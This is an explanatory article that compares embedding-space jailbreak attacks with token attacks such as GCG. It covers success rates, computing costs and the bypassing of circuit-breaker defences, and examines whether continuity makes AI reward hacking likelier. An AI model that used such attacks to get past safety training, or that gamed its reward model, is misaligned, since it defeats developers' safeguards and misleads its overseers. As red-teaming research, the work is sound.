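# Embedding-space attacks on language models and the claim that continuity makes learned rewards easier to exploit

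## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An embedding-space attack makes a language model produce output that its developers trained it not to produce. Language models compute with lists of numbers rather than words, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can change those numbers directly instead of searching for words that would produce them. Such attacks succeed with far less effort than attacks that use words. One explanation is that the numbers are continuous, meaning they can change by any amount, however small, whereas a word can only be replaced by another word. Extending this explanation to AI training leads to the prediction that systems that produce images, sound or video, or that reason in lists of numbers instead of written text, will more easily learn to earn high scores without doing their task well. This prediction assumes that a finding about attacks also holds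 for training, which is a different activity, and it uses "continuous" in more than one sense.

### From text to vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A table then gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), called its embedding, and all of the model's later computation starts from these vectors. An embedding has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. The numbers are learned in training, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "chair".

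Suppose a model has only five tokens and represents each with two numbers instead of thousands. Its embedding space is then a flat sheet with five dots on it: "dog" at (2, 3), "cat" at (3, 3), "chair" at (8, 1), "run" at (5, 8) and "the" at (1, 9). Someone typing text can place an input only on these dots, but the model's arithmetic works just as well on (2.5, 3), halfway between "dog" and "cat", or on (7, 6), far from all five dots. Because the dots have no area, a point picked at random from the sheet will almost surely miss them all.

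Real embedding spaces are even emptier. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) reports that GPT-J, an openly released language model, has 50,257 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, and calls a point that matches no token a "noken". Even if each coordinate could take only two values, high and low, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations, a number with 1,234 digits, and the tokens could occupy at most 50,257 of them. An optimized vector will therefore probably lie far from the nearest token, as *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A vector that is not in the embedding table also has no accurate translation into tokens, a property that *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses to hide the wording of a prompt.

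A soft prompt is a sequence of such free vectors, optimized for a purpose and placed in the model's input beside the ordinary text. The purpose is usually harmless. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses soft prompts to adapt a model to a task, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training a five-position soft prompt for the paper's largest model adjusts only 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per position, and leaves the model's 11 billion weights unchanged.

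An embedding-space attack is a soft prompt with a hostile objective. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model's weights fixed and optimizes input vectors to make a reply that complies with a harmful request as probable as possible. A token attack can have the same objective, but the attacker can only choose entries from the vocabulary. Let L measure how far the model is from giving the target reply, and let the attacker control k positions. The token attacker looks for the tokens t₁, …, tₖ that minimize L(E(t₁), …, E(tₖ)), where E is the embedding table. The embedding-space attacker looks for the vectors e₁, …, eₖ that minimize L(e₁, …, eₖ), and these vectors don't have to be in the table.

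Every sequence of tokens corresponds to a sequence of embedding vectors, so an embedding-space attacker can do anything a token attacker can. The best embedding-space attack is therefore at least as good as the best token attack. Experiments are needed to measure how much better it is and how much sooner an attacker finds it.

### Safeguards, reward models and policies

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from producing certain output. The usual example is refusal, as when a model declines to help a user break into a secure network. Developers use additional training to teach models to refuse, and both token attacks and embedding-space attacks most often target this safeguard.

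The other half of the claim concerns a different kind of network, the reward model, which scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Its developers typically collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train the network to give the preferred answer a higher score. For example, it might score a clear explanation of why the sky is blue 2.1 and a muddled one 0.4.

The policy is the model that developers train to obtain such scores, for instance a chat assistant. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) sets out one common training procedure in full. It samples several answers to the same question, scores each, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 average 2, so the update makes the answer that scored 3 more probable and the one that scored 1 less probable. This policy gradient method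 needs only scores from the reward model.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation rather than by accomplishing the task. For example, a reward model may tend to score long answers above short ones, which Zhang and colleagues list as a documented bias. Training then makes the answers longer and raises the score without improving the answers. Reward hacking is a type of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as literally stated but not its intended purpose.

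### The argument in four steps

In these terms the claim runs as follows.

1. Embedding-space attacks succeed far more easily than token attacks.
2. The reason is that embedding space is continuous and the vocabulary is not.
3. A policy in training against a reward model searches for that model's errors much as an attacker searches for a way past a safeguard.
4. Systems with continuous outputs or continuous reasoning will therefore hack their rewards more.

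The argument depends on an analogy in which the reward model corresponds to the attacked language model, the policy to the attacker, and the policy's output, which the reward model reads, to the attacker's input. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the whole argument for video generators. It considers reward models that read a generator's internal vectors, and lists continuity among the reasons hacking sets in quickly there, "unlike discrete token edits in language models".

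The first step can be tested by measurement. A fair test would use the same model, the same harmful requests and the same criterion for success, and would measure effort in a common unit such as computing time. Schwinn and colleagues report a large gap. Even a large gap would not establish the second step, because replacing tokens with free vectors changes several things at once. That step needs experiments that change one of these things and hold the others fixed, for example by confining the attacker to a few directions of movement or by withholding the gradient.

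The claim that a policy resembles an attacker concerns both incentive and ability, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI assesses separately in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The incentive is high when a reward model supplies the training signal, because exploiting the model is then part of the training objective, even if the "adversary" is no more sophisticated than gradient descent. FAR.AI rates the ability to exploit as only medium, in what it calls a subjective assessment. That ability depends on computing resources and on information about the reward model, which can range from a general idea of how it evaluates outputs to full access to its weights. The argument does not extend to a system that learns by copying demonstrations, which has little incentive of this sort. Evidence for the third step would have to show that ordinary training finds errors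 in ordinary reward models, because a policy draws on outputs it already tends to produce, while an attacker may try anything.

Even if the three premises hold, the conclusion needs its own evidence. "More" could mean that hacking starts earlier, that it happens in more training runs, or that the final gap between score and quality is larger. The difference matters in practice because, as FAR.AI's essay notes, people can correct a reward model during training, but the policy may exploit it faster than they can correct it. A good test would train discrete and continuous systems with the same effort against equally accurate reward models and have people judge the results, since the score itself cannot reveal the failure. The comparison also lacks the guarantee that the attack setting has because its vectors include all the tokens. The images a generator can produce do not include the texts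 a chat assistant can write, and different reward models score the two.

### Four properties behind one word

In its plainest sense, "continuous" means that a small change in the input makes a small change in the result, so an attacker can keep a slight improvement and build on it. There is no small step between "dog" and "cat". Nothing on a computer is strictly continuous, since a pixel usually has one of 256 levels and an embedding consists of numbers with finite precision, but the steps are fine enough for this purpose. However, a continuous space doesn't guarantee that the result changes smoothly. Patel and colleagues suggest that the region between tokens may be "highly jagged and unruly", because training includes no inputs from there.

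A second property is the number of dimensions the attacker controls. At each position, a token attacker makes one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps fifty thousand, while an embedding-space attacker sets thousands of numbers. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, make a similar comparison for a small image that takes up 32 positions in a model's input. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ such images, against at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000. Both figures count discrete options, so the difference between them doesn't depend on continuity. Qi and colleagues nonetheless say that continuity and high dimensionality together make images a weak point. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives only the high dimensionality of images as its example.

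Continuity also makes gradients possible. A gradient shows which way to move each number the attacker controls and how strongly the result will respond. To use one, the attacker also needs access to the model's internals. Discrete search can use gradients too. Patel and colleagues describe AutoPrompt, an older method that uses a gradient to guide the choice among tokens. A search can also work without gradients. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that trains a language model on a reward model's scores alone.

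The distinction matters in practice for rewards because developers can train an image generator either on scores or on the reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to the image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to reward gradients are more prone to hacking. If the hypothesis is right, training a generator with continuous outputs on scores could avoid part of the problem.

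Finally, inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. This is true of almost every point in a text model's embedding space, and *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites earlier work that found soft prompts outside the distribution of token embeddings. But continuous inputs can be familiar, since an image model trains on images, and a string of discrete tokens can be unfamiliar if it is gibberish. Unfamiliar inputs also don't necessarily score highly, so Zhang and colleagues include random token strings as a comparison. Su and colleagues treat departure from the reward model's training data as the root cause of hacking, and continuity as one of the factors that speed up that departure.

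| Property | Embedding-space attack | Token attack | Text policy learning from scores | Image generator learning from reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth change in what the target reads | Yes | No | No | Yes, nearly |
| Freedom of choice | Thousands of numbers per position | One vocabulary item per position | One vocabulary item per position | Thousands of pixel values or more |
| Gradient | Followed directly | At most a guide to substitutions | None from the reward model | Followed directly |
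| Input outside the training data | Almost always | Sometimes | Possible as training proceeds | Possible as training proceeds |

The two kinds of attack differ in every row, and so do the two kinds of training, except in the last.

### Three places where continuity can enter

Embedding-space attacks and attacks through user-uploaded images both exploit continuity in a model's inputs. A policy in training does not normally choose its own inputs, because developers supply the prompts. Continuous inputs to the policy therefore help an outside attacker but give training nothing new to exploit. These attacks are relevant to reward hacking only through the correspondence above, in which the vulnerable input is the reward model's.

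The reward model's input is continuous when the policy's outputs are, as with pictures, sound and video. For a chat assistant, the input is a string of discrete tokens. Training adjusts continuous weights in both cases, and each update to a chat assistant shifts its token probabilities by small amounts. The distinction between discrete and continuous systems is therefore about the reward model's input.

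Intermediate reasoning is the least straightforward case. In latent reasoning, a model passes its working from step to step as vectors instead of writing it out. If the reward model receives only the final answer in words, its input is still discrete, and the vectors can affect the score only through those words. The input becomes continuous if a latent reward model scores the vectors directly. Su and colleagues call this arrangement "unshielded" because no decoder separates the generator's representation from the reward model. However, their vectors represent unfinished video, and a reasoning model's vectors might behave differently.

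A reward model's score is usually continuous too, whereas an automatic check of a mathematical answer tends to return only right or wrong. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) treats the continuous score as a weakness in its own right, because it can rate equally good answers differently. This problem concerns the form of the score, and it can arise as easily with text as with images.

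## How much easier are embedding-space attacks than token attacks?

Embedding-space attacks take hundreds to thousands of times less computing time than token attacks on comparable models. Whether they also succeed more often depends on what researchers count as a success, how many tries they allow and how much computing the token attacker gets. In 2024, embedding-space attacks succeeded far more often on models trained to resist attack. Token attacks have since beaten many such defences, but mostly with large budgets.

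### The 2024 comparison

Schwinn and colleagues published their results twice, in a preprint in early 2024 and in a revised paper at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The attack is the same in both. It places free vectors after a harmful request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. For N requests x₁, …, x_N with target openings y₁, …, y_N, the attack looks for the vectors e that minimize

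(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, e),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the target opening. An opening with probability 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds only 0.7. An individual attack has N = 1 and needs new vectors for every request. A universal attack uses many requests and produces a single set of vectors, which researchers can then try on requests that played no part in the optimization. Agreeing to help isn't harmful in itself, so a separate test has to judge the text that follows.

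The preprint covered four open models with about seven billion parameters each. Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral answer users, while LlamaGuard classifies text as safe or unsafe. At best, individual attacks eventually succeeded on 100% of requests for three of the models and on 99.4% for Vicuna. They needed nine iterations on average to get an affirmative opening, and Schwinn and colleagues reported that they were four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

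The NeurIPS version of the paper adds results for Llama 3, two models hardened against attack, and four token attacks for comparison. Individual embedding-space attacks reached 100% success on every model, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One token attack also reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, while the other three ranged from 0.5% to 93% on those models. The embedding-space attacks took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average and the token attacks 213 to 2,216 seconds. The token attacks therefore took about 150 to 2,000 times as long, a difference of two to three orders of magnitude, and the earlier claim of four orders of magnitude no longer appears in the paper. The embedding-space times were probably measured only up to the first success, because they barely rise on the hardened models, where the attack had ten times as many iterations available.

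The token attack that reached a 100% success rate is the best one to compare with the embedding-space attack, because the two succeed equally often and differ only in effort. It took about 2,000 seconds per request, more than 1,500 times as long as the embedding-space attack. That doesn't include the work of writing a suitable template for each model, which a person has to do first.

Embedding-space attacks plausibly run the model about four orders of magnitude fewer times than token attacks. The standard token attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) imply that GCG runs the target model about 256,000 times to optimize one short string. An embedding-space attack that succeeds after nine iterations runs it nine times, with a gradient calculation each time. The difference in running time is smaller, partly because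 hardware can process many of GCG's runs in parallel. The comparison of runs also overstates the embedding-space attack's advantage, because it sets GCG's full budget against the embedding-space attack's average number of iterations to a first success.

The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both compare universal attacks with fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model's weights until it stops refusing. In the preprint, fine-tuning succeeds on 88.8% of new requests after 50 iterations. The universal attack matches that rate after 30 iterations and reaches 93.6% after 90. In the NeurIPS paper, it matches fine-tuning after nine iterations and reaches 91.6% after 20. The fine-tuning figure is 88.8% in both versions, although the requests and the scoring test changed, so Schwinn and colleagues may have reused it without measuring it again. An iteration of fine-tuning also takes a different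 amount of work from an iteration of the attack. The attack's lead in success rate is small in both versions, and its more solid advantage is that it needed less memory and no examples of harmful replies.

The attacked models still wrote fluent text. Replies from Llama 2 and Mistral scored as more toxic than usual, but Vicuna's did not score significantly higher. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a success in these experiments means the model made a coherent attempt to comply, even if its answer was wrong or useless.

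### What counts as a success

The 100% figures are cumulative because Schwinn and colleagues let the model reply up to twenty times during each attack, as the vectors changed, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. For Llama 2, the preprint also reports a success rate of 68.5% when only the first reply with the target opening was judged, compared with 100% when any harmful reply counted. With one free vector instead of twenty, the corresponding rates were 53.8% and 89.4%.

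A cumulative rate fairly describes the success of an attacker who wants one harmful answer and can discard the failures. But repeated tries raise the cumulative rate of any attack. If an attack works 20% of the time, twenty independent tries would produce at least one success 99% of the time. A comparison with token attacks is therefore fair only if they get as many tries. GCG normally submits only its final string for judgement, as Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*.

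A side experiment by Schwinn and colleagues shows how much the extra tries can contribute. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and asked it 55 questions about the books. Without an attack, it answered 3.6% correctly. The best embedding-space attack raised the cumulative rate, which counts a question as answered if any try is correct, to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. Asking each question 100 times without an attack, with some randomness in the replies, reached 27.8%. On a single try, the model answered 9.7% correctly once the attack had triggered the target opening, compared with 3.6% without an attack. Most of that relative lead disappeared in the cumulative rate.

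Cumulative rates can also hide a change in how often the final vectors succeed. When the preprint's universal attack on Vicuna used twenty free vectors instead of five, the success rate of the final vectors fell from 87.1% to 71.2%, while the cumulative rate fell only from 97.9% to 97.7%.

How each reply is judged matters just as much. For the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues searched replies for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and counted replies without one as harmful. This method counts nonsense as harmful and misses harmful answers that include an apology. They acknowledged the problem and used a trained judge model for the NeurIPS paper.

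Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, measured how much the results of the two tests differ. They ran several attacks through the same pipeline on four small open models and scored each final response with both tests. For the stricter test, they counted a response as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. The table gives the success rates of GCG and of Schwinn and colleagues' embedding-space attack on 520 harmful requests.

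| Model | Embedding-space attack, keywords | GCG, keywords | Embedding-space attack, two judges | GCG, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8% | 81.4% | 46.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 55.4% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.9% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7% | 48.5% | 18.1% | 23.5% |

On three of the four models, which attack scores higher depends on the test used. The embedding-space attack's success rate, as scored by the judges, is 10 to 17 percentage points higher than the token attack's on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen3, and five points lower on Llama 3.2. The keyword score for Llama 3.2 is especially misleading because it is more than four times the rate the judges confirmed. Li and colleagues found that keyword scoring gives credit for repeated text and empty headings.

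These rates are far below the 100% in the NeurIPS paper. Li and colleagues judged one final response per request instead of twenty, and required two judges to agree. They were also presenting a competing attack, and may have put less work into tuning the older one. Even so, their results don't support the claim that any embedding-space attack succeeds every time. With one try and a strict test, the embedding-space attack has a moderate lead over token attacks that varies by model.

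### Distance and cost

Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far their vectors could move. In research on images, an attacker can usually change each pixel only slightly, so all attacks face the same constraint. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, explains that language has no natural equivalent because a realistic attacker can type nearly anything. An embedding-space attack without a limit might therefore succeed because its vectors are larger than any text could produce.

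Two later experiments suggest that limiting the size of the attack vectors weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests whether models resist attacks better when they compute for longer before answering. In one task, the model multiplies numbers and the attacker tries to make it give the correct answer plus one. When the vectors can be any size, the attacker's success rate quickly approaches 100% as the number of vectors grows. When their size is limited, more computing time improves the model's resistance, but an attacker with enough vectors still does well.

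The attack that Li and colleagues introduced changes the vectors of the request itself and keeps them close to where they started. Replacing each changed vector with the nearest token gives back the original request word for word, although tokens are so sparse in embedding space that a vector can move some way before another token becomes the nearest one. By the judges' count, the attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of the 520 requests, against 8% to 38% for GCG. On a second set of 320 requests, it reached 38% to 50%, against 7% to 26% for GCG. Part of this lead comes from making up to four passes at requests the attack hasn't yet broken. On Llama 2, the later passes raised its keyword score from 22% to 60%.

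Attacks are also hard to compare because researchers measure the computation they require in different units. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for counting floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps, because their number stays the same while the clock time of the same attack can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware and how many requests it handles at once. *AdversariaLLM* records operations, clock time and the number of times the attack runs the model, since an attack can rank low on one measure and high on another. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), which tests embedding-space and token attacks on Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, reports each attack's success rate and how fast it produces successes.

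Some of the time a token attack takes may be unrelated to the search. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) finds that token attacks on a model's reasoning take longer than embedding-space attacks, and attributes the difference to an extra check that each rewritten question keeps its original meaning. The experiment's rules require that check, and an embedding-space attack under similar rules would also have to spend time on something like it.

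### Models hardened against attack

The largest gap in success rates appeared on models trained with circuit breakers, a method that redirects the internal vectors leading to harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, which introduced the method in 2024, reports that it protects models against many unfamiliar attacks, including embedding-space attacks. In the paper's tests, embedding-space attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a Mistral model trained this way and 9.6% of requests to a Llama 3 model trained the same way.

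*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test with a better version of the attack. Two changes that required no extra computation raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Judging twenty replies per request instead of one then raised both rates to 100%, so nearly half of the final figure comes from the additional tries. Schwinn and Geisler also checked the judge model by reading some responses themselves. It had wrongly labeled one of 20 randomly chosen responses as harmful, while three of 20 responses it had labeled harmless were actually harmful, so it probably did not inflate the rates.

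On the same two models, the three token attacks that Schwinn and colleagues ran for the NeurIPS paper succeeded on only 0% to 23.3% of requests. They could not run the fourth because it had no template for these models. A universal embedding-space attack succeeded on 97.5% of new requests for the hardened Mistral and 96.3% for the hardened Llama 3. Even the single-reply rates of 52% to 57% were higher than any token attack's rate.

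This could mean that circuit breakers stop token attacks and fail only against embedding-space attacks, or that the token attacks of 2024 were too weak to find text that would work. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned early reports of people bypassing circuit breakers manually.

### Token attacks since 2024

Results from October 2025 support the second explanation. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including circuit breakers. For most of these, attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero. They chose the most promising attack for each defence and adapted it. Some attacks trained a language model to write better attempts, and others searched by repeatedly altering earlier attempts. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Attackers broke all twelve defences, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

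Attack success rates were often far higher than in older tests. Two of the defences use instructions to help a model separate its user's task from commands hidden in a document. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence adds an optimized protective text to the prompt. One automated attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and another 96%.

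So the gap in success rates has narrowed considerably, at least for a token attacker with enough resources. But Nasr and colleagues tested only text attacks, so they didn't compare the two kinds directly. They also warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable even between defences, because each defence had its own test.

Nasr and colleagues also deliberately ignored how much computation an attack takes. They wanted to know whether anyone can break a defence at all, and they think a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for judging defences, but it doesn't show that token attacks now take little computation. Human attackers often do better than automated methods, and Nasr and colleagues still describe token attacks that follow gradients, the kind most like embedding-space attacks, as unreliable.

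The available figures suggest that embedding-space attacks still take much less computing time than token attacks. In February 2025, Beyer and colleagues ran six text-based attacks on 33 open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters. Together the six produced 727 candidate prompts for each harmful request, and they counted as successful if any one prompt worked. Running them took 1,731 seconds per request on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with about five seconds for an embedding-space attack, a ratio of roughly 350. A single text-based attack would have taken less time than all six, but the ratio is within the range of the 2024 measurements.

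The same experiment suggests that both kinds of attack exploit related weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues examined whether tests that take little compute, including embedding-space attacks, could predict how well a model would withstand the full set of attacks. The best linear correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. Models that better resist optimized vectors therefore tend to better resist text attacks too, even though the vectors correspond to no text.

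*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one optimization step against Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations with GCG and about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, roughly four times as many, with a 2025 successor called REINFORCE-GCG. Generating one more reply takes only 3.8 × 10¹² operations, so a single GCG step uses as much computation as 87 further replies. A token attacker can therefore gain some extra success with little computation by sampling more replies instead of optimizing further. Embedding-space attacks got the same benefit from cumulative scoring.

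Embedding-space attacks are easier, but they require access to the model's internals. Schwinn and Geisler call them an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models, whose users normally submit text or images and cannot enter vectors. An attacker also can't simply convert the vectors into text. Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing each vector with its nearest token does not produce an effective token attack.

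## Why is a continuous space easier to search?

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change better than that of a large one. An embedding-space attacker can keep each change small enough for the gradient to be reliable, and so improve the attack step by step. A token attacker can only replace one token with another, which is usually too large a change for the gradient to predict reliably, so it has to run the model to find out whether the replacement helped. Hardly any of the available replacements move the embedding in a useful direction, though this is partly because the space has thousands of dimensions and not only because tokens are discrete. Training a model to resist small changes to its embeddings also protects it against some token attacks, so the two kinds of attack exploit overlapping weaknesses.

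### Small steps and large jumps

In the earlier model with five tokens and two numbers (x, y) per token, "dog" is at (2, 3). In this example, the attacker wants to minimize the loss L = (x − 4)² + (y − 4)². The loss is 5 at "dog" and 0 at (4, 4), where there is no token. The gradient, the rate at which the loss rises with each number, is (2(x − 4), 2(y − 4)), or (−4, −2) at "dog". Increasing either number slightly therefore lowers the loss, and increasing x lowers it twice as fast as increasing y.

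Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the vector, calculates the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient moves the vector from (2, 3) to (2.4, 3.2), where the loss is 3.2. The next step moves it to (2.72, 3.36), where the loss is 2.05, and after ten steps the loss is below 0.06. The attacker never has to compare alternatives, because the gradient always gives the direction of steepest descent. If a step is too long, the attacker can halve it.

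A token attacker who starts at "dog" can calculate the same gradient. If e is the current vector and v is the vector of another token, the estimated loss after the swap is

L(v) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (v − e),

where ∇L(e) is the gradient at e. The estimate assumes that the slope at "dog" stays the same all the way to the new token.

| Replacement for "dog" | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
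| "run" | −17 | 17 |
| "chair" | −15 | 25 |
| "the" | −3 | 34 |
| "cat" | 1 | 2 |

By this estimate, "run" is the best replacement and "cat" the worst, but only "cat" actually lowers the loss. Three of the estimates are negative, which is impossible for this loss. The slope at "dog" does point towards lower loss, but "run", "chair" and "the" all lie far past the minimum, where the loss has risen again.

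Real losses are usually less misleading than this one, otherwise gradients would not help token attacks. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on candidates from the list to find which works best.

Most of the computation in a GCG search goes into testing candidates. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count the passes through a model needed to produce one attack example for training. A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass calculates a gradient. A shortened GCG search takes 2,565 forward passes and only five backward passes, because it tests about 500 candidates for each gradient. An embedding-space search takes ten of each, so it calculates twice as many gradients but needs only 20 passes in total, compared with 2,570 for GCG. These counts compare only the computation needed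 to produce an example, and the two examples may not be equally effective as attacks.

### How tiny changes add up

Small steps can have large effects on a neural network's output. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), which is mainly about such classifiers, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that this happens because the networks behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Some researchers had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

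Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, a weighted sum of its d inputs. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε increases the output most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. The output then rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which equals εmd, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. If m stays the same, doubling the number of inputs doubles this increase, even though each input still changes by at most ε.

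With 4,096 numbers, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, each change contributes only 0.001, but together they add up to 4.1. If the attacker chose each direction by coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel out and the total would typically be about 0.064, or 64 times less. The gradient gives the attacker the right direction for each number. At every step, the attack that Schwinn and colleagues introduced moves each number by the same small amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

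Over short distances, language models seem to be close enough to linear for the rule to work. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a small Google model, to refuse harmful requests whose embeddings an attack had shifted slightly. Training lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 percentage points when the attack used ten short steps, and by 62.5 points when it used one step as long as the whole permitted distance. If the loss were sharply curved, the single step would have missed many harmful shifts, and the training should then have given less protection. The ten-point difference is only four of the 40 test requests, so it doesn't show that one step is better.

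### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

An idealized calculation, which does not measure any real model, can illustrate how much a token attacker loses by having a limited choice of directions. Suppose the loss is exactly linear and the attacker changes a single position. The embedding space has d = 4,096 dimensions, and the vocabulary has V = 32,000 tokens. All the tokens are the same distance r from the current vector, in independent random directions.

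Let ‖g‖ be the length of the gradient. A move of length r at an angle θ to the steepest downhill direction lowers the loss by r‖g‖ cos θ. An embedding-space attacker can move straight downhill, where cos θ is 1, to lower the loss by r‖g‖.

For a random direction in d dimensions, cos θ is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 1/64 here. The token attacker can pick the best of 32,000 such directions. The largest of V random draws is about √(2 ln V) times the typical size, and for 32,000 tokens this factor is about 4.6. The best token therefore has a cos θ of about 4.6/64, or 0.07, which means that it lies about 86 degrees away from the downhill direction. The advantage of the free move is

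√d / √(2 ln V) = 64 / 4.6 ≈ 14.

For equal displacement, the free move therefore lowers the loss about 14 times as much as the best single swap. The approximation √(2 ln V) slightly overstates the effect of the best swap. The expected maximum of 32,000 draws is closer to 4.1, which would make the ratio between 15 and 16.

A larger vocabulary would hardly narrow the gap. The formula depends on the number of tokens only through the square root of its logarithm, so even with a billion tokens, the free move would still be about ten times as effective.

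Reducing the number of dimensions makes far more difference. With 100 dimensions, the formula gives a ratio of 2.2. Below about 21 dimensions it no longer applies, because it would make the best swap better than the best possible move. In two dimensions, 32,000 random directions are about a hundredth of a degree apart on average, so some token lies almost exactly downhill and the advantage disappears. The two-dimensional space is just as continuous as the one with 4,096 dimensions, so in this example continuity gives an attacker a much better direction only when the space has too many dimensions for the tokens to cover.

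Real models depart from these assumptions in ways that could raise or lower the ratio. Related words have similar embeddings, so a real vocabulary has fewer distinct directions than 32,000 random vectors would. But models learn to respond to the differences between tokens, so the gradient may point towards real tokens more often than by chance. The loss is also far from linear over the length of a swap. A few swaps may work much better than the gradient predicts, and a token attacker who tests enough candidates can find them. The ratio of 14 therefore doesn't measure relative success rates or computing times, which also depend on how many steps an attack takes and how much computation each step requires.

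### Rounding vectors to real tokens

Schwinn and colleagues' failure to turn optimized vectors into an effective token attack suggests that the vectors don't end up near useful tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates this failure in more detail. The attack targets reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and tries to keep them writing steps until they reach their length limit. With a single optimized vector in its input, a reasoning model based on Llama reached a 4,000-token limit on all 50 school mathematics problems tested, compared with 2% without the vector.

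Rounding the vector to the nearest token destroyed the effect, and the attack's loss typically returned to its value before optimization. To fix this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried other measures of distance. They also tried rounding the vector at regular intervals during optimization, hoping it would settle near a usable token, but the loss jumped after each rounding and the jumps did not shrink over time. Finally, they tested points on the straight line between two vectors from separate runs. The attack worked at and near both ends, but after rounding it failed at every point.

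Another remedy was to add random noise to the vector during optimization to make the attack tolerate errors. The optimization still converged when the noise had ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but rounding the result again destroyed the effect. The linear account may explain why the vector could withstand so much noise but not rounding. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any particular direction, including the one that matters to the attack. Rounding moves the vector back to the vocabulary, so it may undo much of the movement that made the vector effective. The optimization may also have lengthened the vector to make the noise relatively smaller, moving it even further from the tokens.

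Zhang, Zhang and colleagues eventually made the attack work from typed text by altering the model so that certain text produced the optimized vector. Their 100% success rate across four reasoning models depends on that alteration, so it is not the success rate of an ordinary token attack.

When the changes to an embedding are much smaller, by contrast, rounding recovers the original token. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) slightly perturb the embeddings in a small Llama model's training data to help it learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. To test whether the perturbations amounted to a change of wording, they matched each perturbed vector with the most similar token. On all six tasks, every vector matched its original token. The similarity to any other token was at least 0.07 lower, on a scale from −1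 to 1.

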